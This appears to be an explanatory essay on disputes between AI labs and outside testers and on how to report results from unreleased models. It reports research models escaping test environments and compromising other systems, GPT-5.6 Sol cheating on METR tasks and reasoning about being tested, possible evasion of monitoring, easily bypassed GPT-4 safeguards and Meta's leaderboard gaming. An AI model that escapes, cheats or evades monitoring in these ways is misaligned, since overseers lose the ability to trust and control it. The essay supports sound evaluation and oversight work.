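### What happened by December

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues recommended that OpenAI honour its promise to embed outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk freely with independent safety groups. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with such groups. OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, so the test is whether the rules appear and are any good.

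On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about what they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer.

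The word "whistleblower" fits this case poorly, because these three say they revealed nothing and did their work with the company's knowledge. A law that protects people who report wrongdoing might not protect an employee whose job is to answer a tester's questions.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four groups that signed agreements in November. Their fear of much narrower access came closer to what happened. But OpenAI had argued for tight limits on METR's access before the dismissals, so the dismissals may have had little effect on the terms.

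The effect on employees who stayed is hard to measure. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, and Wang worried that staff would be too scared to tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have an interest in the dispute, and their evidence is second-hand. But their worry is plausible, and employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to tell a reporter so. Mowshowitz noticed that nobody then working at OpenAI had commented.

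Some of the suspicion came from OpenAI's history. In April 2024 it dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that nobody outside the company knew what the information was. Two months later, Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that he had removed what he considered sensitive from a brainstorming document about safety, then sent it to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI considered part of the remaining text confidential. Balesni says he took similar care with his proposal two years later. In both cases the author decided what was sensitive, or at least did the editing, and the company may have had a different standard.

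### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 test

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur whose company was an OpenAI customer, was an outside tester who lost his access. He got an early version of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, more than six months before its release. He joined OpenAI's red team and worked on it nearly full time for about two months. He told the story on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, and in a series of posts in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had briefly removed Altman.

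The version Labenz tested had not been trained to refuse requests, and it helped with practically anything he asked. He was impressed by its abilities and alarmed by how little seemed to restrain it. OpenAI gave the testers little guidance, and many of them hardly took part. When the company supplied a version that was supposed to be safer, he found its safeguards easy to get round. He couldn't tell whether OpenAI was preparing better ones, because the staff he dealt with told testers very little about its plans.

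Labenz asked a few people he trusted in AI safety for advice, then approached a member of OpenAI's board. He was disturbed to learn that the board member had not tried GPT-4. Soon afterwards, OpenAI removed Labenz from the project, saying it had heard that he was discussing the model with outsiders.

Labenz admitted that he had consulted people outside the project, so OpenAI had a reason to end his access other than his criticism. A company that is keeping a model secret can't let each tester decide whom else to tell. But he had consulted outsiders because he couldn't get an answer within the project, and he lost his access just after he took his concerns to the people who oversaw the company. Even if the timing was a coincidence, another tester who heard about this might keep quiet.

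He told the story a year after the events, and readers have only his side of the private conversations. But he also said, in OpenAI's favour, that the company had been doing more safety work than he could see at the time, and that the released GPT-4 was much better controlled than the version he had tested. One email from OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, telling testers that stronger safeguards were coming, might have prevented the dispute.

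### The Sora protest

In November 2024, some testers broke off relations with OpenAI. The company had given several hundred artists free early access to Sora, its video-generation model. On 26 November, some of them put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora using the artists' access. OpenAI suspended early access for everyone about three hours later.

In an open letter on the same page, the artists objected to finding faults and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI would hold a competition to choose a few of them and screen their films, which the artists considered a poor reward. They also complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They concluded that the company wanted them more for publicity than for their opinions. They said they were not against AI as a tool for art.

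OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool. This was a fair answer to the complaint about unpaid work, because the artists could have declined or left, but it did not address the complaint about approval. If a company publishes only the videos it likes, the public gets a flattering picture of the model, and the artists' names make that picture more convincing.

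The protest got the artists' complaints into the press, but other artists who had not agreed to it lost access in the middle of their projects. The public got about three hours with a model that OpenAI released two weeks later anyway. The page did not give out the model's weights, so the company could end the leak by switching off access. A similar protest with a model that can plan cyberattacks could do serious harm in three hours, and labs can point to this episode when they demand stricter controls on testers.

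### How each side loses trust

A lab mostly fears losing control of information. It can't see what an employee says in a private chat or whom a tester asks for advice, so when a secret gets out, everyone who talks to outsiders becomes a suspect. OpenAI's investigators looked at Greenblatt and the people who knew him, although by late October nothing public showed that any of them was the source. The lab also fears publicity it can't answer, so it has reason to prefer testers who stay calm and to cut contact with someone who seems to be preparing a public complaint.

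Testers lose trust when they get no explanations. Labenz got no useful answer about safeguards and assumed the worst. Google didn't answer Marcus's requests for access to Imagen, and he guessed that the company was hiding a bad result. Neither had proof, but a short reply would have left them less to guess about. Favouritism also reduces trust, because testers who see others get better treatment without a stated reason tend to suspect that flattery explains it. After a dismissal or removal, those who remain also have to consider whether the same could happen to them.

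The employees who work with testers have the most to lose, because they may be fired if an answer turns out to break a rule, while the benefit of a helpful answer goes to the tester and perhaps the public. When the rules are unclear, refusing to answer is safest for the employee, even if the company would have been happy with an answer. Alexander warns that accusations can use up a lab's goodwill, which is one way staff come to refuse. The October dismissals suggest that an employer's own conduct can also frighten staff into refusing.

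The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about safety. Whether a model can reason without writing its thoughts down affects how well anyone can monitor it, and would also interest competitors. The House Democrats' proposed promise not to punish staff for sharing "safety information" would therefore not settle the hardest cases. An employee dismissed for sharing a model's architecture could argue that the architecture was the safety problem, but OpenAI could still say it was a trade secret.

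### Rules that would have helped

Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic announced instructions to its own staff that deal with part of this problem. According to Hindustan Times, they list the categories of information that employees should not share with METR's team, including model architectures. Balesni's work would still have been a borderline case, because he wanted companies to avoid a type of design and did not necessarily need to describe OpenAI's own.

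The table sets out a written rule for each dispute and the disagreement it would probably have left.

| Dispute | Rule that would have helped | What might still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's messages to METR and Greenblatt | A list of named contacts and approved channels, with all messages kept | OpenAI could still have objected to what he said |
| Balesni's and Aschenbrenner's documents | A second person clears each document, and both sides keep the exact version | The company might refuse to clear anything critical |
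| Wang's access to an inbox | Access that expires on a set date | OpenAI says the access was not the problem |
| Labenz's conversations | A list of people a tester may consult, and a named person who must answer safety concerns | The answer might not have satisfied him |
| The Sora artists' complaints | Terms on pay, a deadline for approving videos, and a way to object or resign publicly | Some artists might still have found the terms exploitative |

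Named contacts would have helped in most of these cases, but naming them can also restrict testers. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits its conversations to employees the company has approved. This protects the approved employees, because nobody can accuse them of talking to Apollo without permission. It also discourages everyone else from talking, including an engineer who knows about a problem the approved staff have missed. A better rule would name a few people who must answer a tester's questions, and let other employees answer too if they keep a record and avoid the forbidden categories.

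A record of what the company has cleared is probably the easiest protection. After a call, the tester can send the employee a short note through the company's own system, listing the subjects they discussed and any documents the employee promised. The note takes five minutes to write and later shows what the employee did and did not pass on. Testers should avoid asking staff to move to a private app, even for convenience. If a conversation needs encryption, the company can approve an encrypted tool that keeps the messages.

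When a lab ends someone's access or employment, it should give that person the reasons in writing, with enough detail to answer, though it doesn't have to publish them. Companies have an incentive to stay vague, and one with a weak case will resist giving written reasons because they let other people judge whether the punishment was fair. Mowshowitz cites Aschenbrenner's account that OpenAI told him exactly which action got him fired, and observes that telling him made the company look worse. Testers therefore need to get a promise of written reasons into the contract before the test starts, while the lab still wants something from them.

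A tester's appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. This could be a board committee or an outside arbitrator whom both sides choose in advance. Labenz did reach a board member, but he had no agreed procedure to follow, and OpenAI could treat his search for advice as a breach of confidence. A procedure would have let him complain without breaking a rule, and let the board consider his warning about GPT-4 separately from the question of whom he had told.

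These rules can reduce the damage when an employee leaves or stops replying, but they cannot stop a lab from dropping a tester it dislikes when the contract ends. A tester should ask for at least two contacts at the start, so that the work does not depend on one person, and should write to the second if the first stops answering. Pressing the silent employee or complaining about them in public is unwise. They may be ill, busy or under investigation, and repeated messages from an outsider could make an investigation worse for them.

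## Reporting and judging a result from an unreleased model

Thorsten Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. His examples are incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which research models got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, and outsiders could not have discovered or reproduced them. Results from unreleased models are similarly hard to verify, because readers usually can't rerun the test and so depend on the tester's account of how it was done.

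Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Readers need more detail when the model is unreleased, because the lab controls so much of the test. A report should state the model version, who operated it, who chose the prompts and when, and how many attempts the tester made and how many they showed. It should also state what the model refused, what the tester changed, what the lab could edit, and whether anyone repeated the test after release.

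### Which version did the tester use?

A score applies to one version of a model, but readers tend to associate it with the model's name. OpenAI's o3 shows how much versions with the same name can differ.

In December 2024, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. The puzzles are easy for people, but OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored only 5%. The preview scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize presented the scores alongside Sam Altman at an OpenAI event.

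OpenAI released o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the public model scored 41% on the same private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Chance is very unlikely to explain a drop of more than 20 points on 100 puzzles. OpenAI confirmed that the public model was a different one, able to handle images as well as text and tuned for chat and other products. It also had less computing power available for each answer and, unlike the preview, had not been trained directly on ARC-AGI puzzles. Because all of this changed at once, outsiders can't tell how much each difference affected the score.

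ARC Prize's description of the training also changed. In December, it wrote that OpenAI had used 75% of the public training set. In April, it wrote that the preview's training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could mean a larger collection. The April wording may just be looser, but a tester who relies on the lab for such a fact should quote the lab's exact statement.

The December score was still good evidence of what OpenAI could achieve with that preview and a large budget, but it was a poor guide to how the public model would perform. ARC Prize handled the problem well by adding a notice to the top of the original article and testing the public model within a week of its release.

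LMArena runs a leaderboard on which users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users then noticed that the model Meta had released didn't write in the same expressive, emoji-filled style. The confusion arose because Meta had submitted a variant adjusted for conversation.

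LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the variant gave longer and more engaging answers than the public model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When LMArena tested the unmodified version, several older models beat it, including GPT-4o.

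According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had put "Experimental" in the variant's name, and LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. That is a partial defence, but readers couldn't tell from the label what was different about the model. By September 2025, LMArena's leaderboard policy restricted listings to generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

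A useful report includes the exact name of the model version tested, the dates of access and every known difference from the released product. If the lab won't tell the tester whether the version is final, the report should include that too.

### Who ran the model, and who chose the prompts?

Asking who ran the model can reveal unannounced changes to the prompts or settings. In the o3 preview test, ARC Prize supplied the puzzles, but OpenAI chose whether the model produced six or 1,024 samples for each one. ARC Prize disclosed this, so readers know that the two organisations shared control of the test.

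With AI agents, the operator also supplies a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and see the results. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness called ReAct and warned that a harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Someone who tests the same model in OpenAI's Codex might see a different rate, so a report that names only the model is incomplete. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues add in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it is hard to work out which component made an agent better or worse.

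Where the prompts came from affects how far a result can be trusted. If the lab saw them, or very similar ones, before it finished training, the model may have scored well because it was trained on them. ARC Prize accepted the o3 preview's score for its leaderboard, but it hadn't tested a version without the ARC-AGI training, so it couldn't say how much that training had helped. If the tester chose the prompts after seeing some answers, the report may include only the failures, or only the successes.

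The double-blind test of Gemini, described earlier, prevents the lab from preparing for the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as a way to build trust in tests that use private questions. But secret questions also prevent readers from judging whether the test was fair. The institute that supplied the questions took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research.

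A tester with no special equipment can at least prove that they chose the prompts before the test, whether they got access through a formal programme or as a favour from staff. Before testing, they put the prompts in a file, compute its cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and publish the hash. Afterwards they publish the file, and anyone can check that it matches.

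### How many attempts were there, and which ones count?

In the Imagen bet, counting the best of ten attempts made the model look more reliable than it was. The same thing can happen less visibly when a lab tests many versions of a model and publishes one score.

Willison quotes researchers who had submitted their own model to LMArena's leaderboard and learned that some companies were privately testing several variants there. They counted as many as 27 variants from Meta in one month before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, and luck in the voting gave each score a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above its true value.

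LMArena replied that it publishes the score only for the model a company releases. This stops a company from advertising the score of a variant it keeps private, but the published score is still biased if it is based on the same votes the company used to choose which variant to release. Using only votes cast after the choice would remove this bias.

Missing attempts can mislead readers just as much. At its highest reasoning setting, the public o3 answered 37 of the 100 private puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Depending on how it did on the other 63, its full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize found that the answers o3 returned sooner were more often correct, so the 82% was probably too high. It kept the result off its leaderboard. At the medium setting, o3 left seven puzzles unanswered and ARC Prize counted them as wrong, so its score of 53% would have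 risen to at most 60% if it had solved all seven.

METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR published an estimate for each way of counting those attempts, so readers could see how much the result depended on the scoring. A single estimate could have led them to attribute the effect of the scoring to the model.

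### What did the model refuse, and what did the tester change?

A refusal can look like a lack of ability, and rewriting a prompt to avoid one can make the task easier or harder. Alexander's use of robots might have done either. A report of the result should print both wordings and count refusals separately from failures.

Suppose a model refuses 20 prompts out of 100 and answers 60 of the remaining 80 correctly. Its success rate is 60% for a customer who needs an answer to every prompt, but 75% on the prompts it attempted. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives only one should specify which. For a dangerous ability, even the higher figure may understate what the model can do, because it may have refused the prompts that would have revealed the danger. Testing a version without safeguards can show whether this happened.

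### What could the lab edit?

Readers can judge whether an unfavourable result might be missing if they know what the lab could remove from a report, but they often aren't told. NPR reports that companies can give little detail in system cards about how outside testers reached a result, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now". The report should also disclose any rights the lab had but didn't use, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

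A tester's report should also mention work that the tester dropped. SecureBio disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its assessment of OpenAI's Astra for lack of time. If it had published only its results, readers could have mistaken a shortened assessment for a complete one. Other testers probably also have to decide whether to disclose work they dropped. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

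The report should also include disagreements. The AI Evaluator Forum wants labs to let embedded evaluators disclose where their conclusions differ from each other's or from the lab staff's. A single agreed conclusion could hide that the tester and the lab interpreted the same data differently.

### Did anyone repeat the test after release?

Repeating a test on the public model can catch several of these errors at once. ARC Prize did this with o3, using the same private puzzles and publishing the differences between the two versions. Testers planning a repeat should save the exact settings and keep some prompts secret until then, since the lab may otherwise train on them.

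A comparison between the version METR tested and the public version would be cleaner for GPT-5.6 Sol than for o3, because METR tested Sol's final checkpoint. If METR ran the public version in the same harness, a large change in the rate of cheating would probably come from safeguards or settings OpenAI had added around the model. The time horizon would be much less useful for detecting a change, because METR's main estimate of about 11 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. A second estimate of 20 hours would not show that anything had changed.

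Some results are hard to check even after a model is released, because repeating the test is expensive. Chen and colleagues report that testing several agents on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. ARC Prize later estimated that running the o3 preview at its higher computing level on 100 puzzles would have cost about $456,000. It published the prompt, attempts and results from its high-compute test, so other researchers could examine them without paying for a new run.

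### Why access is not evidence

After the leading labs promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make sure the results would be useful. Access determines what testers can examine, but the strength of a result depends on how likely they were to notice a problem if there was one.

Suppose readers think there is a probability p that a model has some dangerous flaw. A test finds the flaw with probability d if it exists, and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists falls to

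p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If the probability p that a model has a problem is 20% before testing, and the chance d that the test would detect the problem is 90%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2%. If d is 50%, the probability is still 11%, and if d is 10%, it is 18%, so readers learn almost nothing from the test. Giving outside researchers badges and laptops makes a clean result more informative only if it raises d.

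A test result may be less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that the company was losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and argued that ordinary testing before launch can't show whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because testers would need deep access to the lab's internal systems to find out.

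Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if testers lack access or resources, or if labs ignore the findings when making decisions. Apollo proposes that testers try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer and publish the outcome. This is better than a general promise of access because testers can find that a claim such as "training did not reward subversion" is false. But a lab may offer only claims it expects to survive testing, so testers should also be able to propose claims and publish a list of those the lab refused to have tested.

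Researchers can draw too broad a claim from a well-run test. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety evaluations as experiments and asks what they measured and which claims that supports. Chen and colleagues give the example of a randomised trial by METR in which people using AI agent tools for software development took longer to finish their tasks, contrary to expectations. A high score on coding problems would not have predicted the slowdown.

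### The questions applied to three results

The table applies the questions to the Imagen bet, the o3 preview and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Question | Imagen bet (September 2022) | o3 preview (December 2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Imagen before public access | A preview that differed from the later product | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
| Who operated it? | A Google employee, with permission | ARC Prize, with sample sizes set by OpenAI | METR, through an API |
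| Who chose the prompts, and when? | The two bettors, before the test | ARC Prize, which kept the puzzles private; the model had trained on public ones | METR, which used its existing set of software tasks |
| How many attempts? | Ten images per scene, four of them shown | 6 or 1,024 samples per puzzle | Several estimates, depending on how METR counted cheating |
| What was refused or changed? | Robots replaced people, and a filter blocked some requests | Nothing reported | No refusals reported; METR normally scored cheating as failure |
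| What could the lab edit? | No review reported | Not stated | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Was there a repeat after release? | Only with later models | Yes, with a different model under the same name | None in the June report |
| What can a reader safely conclude? | Imagen sometimes drew a complex scene correctly | This preview could solve most of the puzzles if given enough computing power | The model often cheated, and its time horizon is very uncertain |

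The Imagen bet involved the weakest access of the three, but readers could correct Alexander's report of the result. He published the prompts, the rules and enough images for Surge AI's raters to reject two of the three passes he had claimed. A lab might give a specialist organisation much better access, then report the outcome in one sentence of a system card, without the number of attempts or the terms of the tester's access. Readers would learn less from that sentence than from Alexander's mistaken report, because they could not check it.

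Formal access is still much better for measuring how often something happens. ARC Prize tested the public o3 on 100 puzzles, so the model's score of 53% is accurate to within about ten percentage points, while five scenes were too few to show much about Imagen's success rate. Formal access also lets a tester examine how a model reached its answers. If an employee had run METR's tasks as a favour and sent back only the final scores, an outsider could have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours without knowing that the model had cheated.
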